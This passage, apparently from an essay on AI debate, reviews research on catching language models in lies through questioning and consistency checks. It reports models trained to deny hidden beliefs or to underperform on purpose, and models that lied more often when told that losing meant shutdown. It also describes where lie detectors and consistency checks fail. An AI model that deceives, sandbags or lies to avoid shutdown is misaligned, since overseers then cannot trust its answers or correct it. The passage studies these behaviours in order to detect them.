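Interviewers also have trouble catching a suspect unprepared. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) tried to defeat the repeat strategy by calling people back after a week without warning and making them answer quickly. A frozen copy gets no warning either, and it cannot repeat what another copy has just said. Its input contains the whole debate up to that point, so an honest copy doesn't have to rebuild an old memory, which is one of the main reasons honest people are inconsistent. Sampling noise remains, so a judge who treats every added or missing detail as a contradiction would still penalize the honest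 side.

Like cross-examination, the SUE technique also makes someone commit to an answer before learning why it matters. The human results suggest that this works best when the answer can be compared with something outside the testimony. Where possible, a debater should therefore question a copy about a point the judge can check, such as a calculation or a quotation, and show the result of the check afterwards. If the judge has only two conflicting statements, they still have to work out which one is false.

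The courtroom studies show that questions need careful wording. A leading question such as "You don't really mean the air as well, do you?" fits within the length limit in the 2020 rules. Huang and Zhang found that language models also change their answers under this kind of pressure. Using a new copy for each question stops the pressure from building up, but a series of follow-up questions to one copy could push it into changing its answer. The children's recovery a week later suggests that a simple check would be to put the same question in neutral words to copies that have not seen the earlier ones. If they give the original answer, the questioner probably caused the change.

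## Experiments that question language models to find contradictions

A language model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth, because someone told it to lie, or because its training or situation gives it a reason to mislead. A detection method that works in one case can fail in another, and published accuracy figures often combine them. In debate, lies are the main concern, since the two debaters normally run on the same model and know the same things. Outside debate, researchers have tested several ways of using questions to expose false answers, and two of the experiments closely resemble questioning frozen copies.

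### One model examining another

Cohen and three colleagues had one model question another about its factual claims. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before judging a claim correct or incorrect. The researchers also counted a claim as rejected when the examiner reached no clear verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of examinations.

The experiment used 1,000 questions from each of four sets. The table shows results with ChatGPT as both examiner and examinee, where a claim was rejected if the examiner judged it false in at least two of three examinations. The last column shows the share of false claims that ChatGPT withdrew when simply asked whether it was sure.

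| Question set | False claims rejected | True claims rejected | False claims withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 76% | 3% | 25% |
| TriviaQA | 81% | 4% | 18% |
| Natural Questions | 76% | 12% | 29% |
| PopQA | 84% | 15% | 36% |

These were mostly honest mistakes. In a separate test, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, and the examiner rejected 87% to 99% of them. These answers were probably easier to catch because the model could have answered correctly and was told only to make the false claim, not to defend it under questioning.

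The example examinations show two ways this can go wrong. In one, the examiner missed a contradiction in the transcript. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under questioning, it said that the shape has eight faces, 12 edges and eight corners, and the examiner accepted the claim. These answers can't all be true, because the corners minus the edges plus the faces of any convex polyhedron must equal 2, and here they give 8 − 12 + 8 = 4.

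The other example started with a true claim, that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the US Capitol. Under questioning, GPT-3 wrongly called the figure the Statue of Liberty. This conflicted with the original claim, which the examiner rejected even though the error was in the later answer.

Frozen copies would have kept the examined model from adjusting its later answers to match its earlier ones, but they would not have helped in either example. In debate, the opponent could point out the error about the octahedron, whereas Cohen's examiner had to detect it without help.

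### Comparing repeated answers

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) used no examiner and instead compared a model's answer with its other answers to the same request. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more versions of each with more randomness. Another model checked whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence of the original. A sentence counted as more suspect when fewer versions supported it.

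Averaged over different thresholds, 93.4% of the sentences the method flagged were at least partly false. Flagging at random would have given 73%, the share of the 1,908 sentences that human readers had marked as at least partly false. On a harder test, finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the method scored 53.2%, compared with 29.7% for chance. The researchers didn't choose a threshold, so the method has no single false alarm rate.

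Comparing each sentence with the opening of the real Wikipedia article, instead of with the other versions the model wrote, raised the score in the harder test to 65.3%. Outside evidence also worked better in interviews with suspects.

Later researchers have refined the method and still use it for comparison. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks individual facts instead of whole sentences, and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) tests a version that compares wording.

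Detecting errors by looking for contradictions relies on wrong answers varying more than right ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that don't vary. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. They tested a detector based on semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it rates a random error as more suspicious than a random correct answer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

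Part of that gap follows from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors because every sample agreed, so a detector that looks for disagreement was bound to miss them. The trend with model size is more informative, because varying errors became much rarer in larger models while self-consistent ones did not. For example, if a small model makes 20 varying errors and five self-consistent ones per 100 questions, comparing samples could catch at most 80% of its errors. If a larger model makes five of each, the limit falls to 50%.

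Frozen copies would also repeat a self-consistent error, and an opponent running on the same model would probably share the error. A questioner running on a different model might not share it. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the 2020 argument for cross-examination assumes that both debaters have the same knowledge, and using a second model would weaken that assumption.

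### Asking a liar unrelated questions

In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) separated lies from mistakes by counting a wrong answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. GPT-3.5 stood by its lies when answering more than 80% of follow-up questions, without being told to. It never admitted lying when asked "Did you just lie?"

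After a suspected lie, one detector asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions about other things. Some concern lying, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?", some are simple factual questions, and some make no sense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. A simple statistical model then uses the answers to estimate the probability that the earlier statement was a lie.

Each of the 48 questions is added to the conversation as it stood just after the suspected lie, without the other questions, which is much like questioning 48 frozen copies of the model. The detector looks for patterns in the answers that were common after lies in its training examples, not for contradictions between the answers.

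The detector had an AUC close to 1 when GPT-3.5 had been told to lie. In role-play where lying served a goal, such as selling a dog of an unhealthy breed, the AUC was 0.76. When a model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Using the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers raised the last figure to 0.74. The false alarm rate depends on the threshold, and no single threshold worked in every setting.

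The detector also gave false alarms when the model had been instructed to lie but hadn't yet done so. Its scores closely tracked how likely the model was to lie in its next answers. In debate, the detector might therefore flag a true statement by a debater assigned to the false side, even though the judge needs to know whether that statement is true.

At the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) retested the approach on recent open models in *Did you lie?*. They used 50 unrelated questions and trained a new detector for each model. They set the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. The median across 20 models was 0.81 for lies the models had been told to tell.

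Cooney and colleagues also trained models to have something to hide. One acted on the belief that its user was female, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately did badly at mathematics in English. To check that the models were lying and not just repeating a learned response, the researchers kept only cases where the model's private reasoning showed the hidden belief.

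On these trained models, the unrelated-questions detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.50, the level at which a detector flags honest answers as often as lies. It was 0.85 for instructed lies on the original models. The detector's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Training is not the only reason for the fall, since the detector also did badly when the model was instructed, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender.

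A direct question worked somewhat better when the researchers read the model's internal activity as it answered. They asked "Did you lie in the last message?" and used a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. The probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the trained models. The answers themselves would be harder to trust, because Llama 3.3 70B, which had not been trained to hide anything, falsely confessed in response to four of 22 direct questions, for example by saying that it had a hidden objective.

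Other recent work also uses questions mainly to make a probe more effective. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks 13 kinds of follow-up question, including consistency checks and questions delayed by unrelated conversation, and then reads the model's internal activity. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and a prewritten answer, "Yes", before applying the probe. This made little difference on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, it improved detection on some datasets with Llama models but worsened it with Qwen models.

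### Finding a lie with an indirect question

Cooney and colleagues checked for hidden beliefs by asking indirect questions, a method closer to cross-examination than their detectors are. They asked the model that believed its user was female to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, and it used the feminine "je suis allée". In a separate conversation, it answered that it had no information about the user's gender. Across a set of indirect questions, the models with a hidden belief about gender revealed it in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when built on Qwen 3.6. These figures count both visible answers and private reasoning.

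A questioner could show a judge the translation next to the denial. This wouldn't require the model to confess or the judge to see its internal activity. But the questioner would have to guess what the model was hiding and find a question whose answer depended on it. Erasing the debate from a copy's memory removes an instruction to lie, but not a reason to lie that the model learned in training. An indirect question is more promising than a direct one for exposing a lie that comes from training.

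*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) uses a pair of questions to separate ignorance from deception without telling the model to lie. The first is a hard question about whether a path exists through a chain of links, one of which is broken. The second is about the broken link alone. A model that gets both wrong may lack the information, so it scores zero for deception. A model scores higher if it answers correctly that the link is broken but still answers that the path exists.

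This is only partial evidence of deception, because the model may have failed to apply a fact it had learned. The distinction may not matter much to a debater questioning a frozen copy. If the copy answers that one step in the argument is wrong, the honest debater can use that response whether the original answer was a lie or a mistake.

### Copies that each deny a different answer

Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, used copies of a conversation to expose contradictions. In a guessing game, a model secretly chose an object from a short list, such as pen, pencil and marker, and answered some general questions about it. The software then made one copy of the conversation for each object that still fitted the answers, and in each copy asked the model whether that object was its choice. If the model had kept its choice, it should have said "yes" in exactly one copy.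 The researchers counted a game as deceptive if the model said "no" in every copy.

Nobody told the models to lie, but the instructions sometimes gave them a reason:

| Model | No threat | Told that a "yes" loses the game | Told that losing means shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |

The first column is a check on false alarms. If a general preference for "no" or chance variation explained the blanket denials, some would probably have appeared there too, given about 300 games per model.

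Each copy's "no" is believable by itself, and the judge can see the contradiction only by comparing all the answers. Questioning separate copies could also help with an evasive debater. If one copy denies that "the iceberg" includes the air and another denies that it means only the ice, the debater has ruled out both readings, unless it can name a third.

Lying was easier to detect in this game than in a debate for two reasons. First, the list contained every possible choice, and the models had to write down their chosen object in each reply, so the researchers could also have checked a denial against the written choice. Second, the copies could not win by telling the same lie. A dishonest debater could have all its copies claim the same false object, and this test would then find exactly one "yes".

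The copies had to be taken after the model had chosen. That moment may be hard to find when a model decides to lie partway through its reasoning. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for it by restarting the reasoning from successive points and comparing how often the continuations turn deceptive. A debater could use the same idea to choose where to freeze a copy, since an earlier copy might still answer honestly.

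### Checks that don't need the right answer

All these experiments used questions with known answers, or lies that the researchers could identify. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for errors where no human could say what the right answer was. They asked groups of questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't must add up to 100%. If a model gives 70% and 60%, at least one is wrong, though nobody can tell which.

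For forecasts about the future, they measured each violation on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it was above 0.2. For negated questions, the measure is

|P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|,

so the example scores 0.3. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negated pairs and 12.5% of questions reworded without changing the meaning. On questions about how a quantity such as a sports record would change over the years, the figure was 16.0%. It was 58.8% on groups of questions linked by Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to that of B given A. When the researchers asked identical questions repeatedly, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations in the rewording test.

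In principle, a consistency check has no false alarms, because if the answers break the rule being checked, at least one of them is wrong. False alarms can still occur when two questions meant to be equivalent differ slightly in meaning. Passing is very weak evidence that the answers are correct, since a model that answered 50% to everything would pass the negation, rewording and Bayes' rule checks perfectly without giving any useful information.

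A very good system can also be wrong in some cases. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, sometimes gave very different ratings to the same position after researchers rotated or mirrored the board. Large differences were rare in random positions, but the researchers found up to nine times as many failures when they used a search designed to make the ratings disagree.

A dishonest debater could search an honest expert's answers for contradictions in the same way. These checks help an honest questioner because a judge can apply them without knowing the subject. One copy of the model could estimate the probability that a statement is true, another could estimate the probability that it is false, and the judge would only have to check that the two add up to 1.

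### When training rewards consistency

Debate with frozen copies would train models to avoid contradictions that an opponent can find. A related method, internal coherence maximization, shows that consistency can be a useful training signal. In the version described in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a model labels a set of questions, and software changes labels that conflict logically. The software then splits the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has it relabel the group left out. It repeats this for every group over several rounds. The labels gradually become easier to predict from one another, without a human supplying correct answers.

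*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind, which it says include debate, have matched training on correct labels. It attributes their success to the model's earlier training on huge amounts of text, which makes some sets of answers more probable than others. Consistency then helps the model use what it learned. If the model learned a falsehood that fits with the rest of what it learned, the same process could reinforce it.

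*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tests whether models prefer the truth when a falsehood is equally consistent. The researchers trained small models (up to 86 million parameters) on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers. When the errors were random, the largest model assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answer, with the rest spread over the possible errors. When all the errors followed one false rule, models of four sizes assigned the correct answer between 43.5% and 48.8%. These figures fell slightly below half mostly because the false answers were shorter, so the models had no real preference for the truth.

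With two different false rules, the models preferred the correct answer to a single false one in 79.1% of comparisons, but gave it only 47.8% of the total probability. The correct answer looked stronger in each comparison because the two rules split the support for falsehood. These models were tiny and learned from artificial data, so the percentages may not carry over to a debater, but the results do show that a consistent falsehood can be as easy to learn as the truth.

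Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Strong violations on negated questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Training against a fixed list of checks could likewise produce a debater that passes those checks and contradicts itself elsewhere. An opponent can keep looking for new questions, so the debater can't know in advance what it will be asked.
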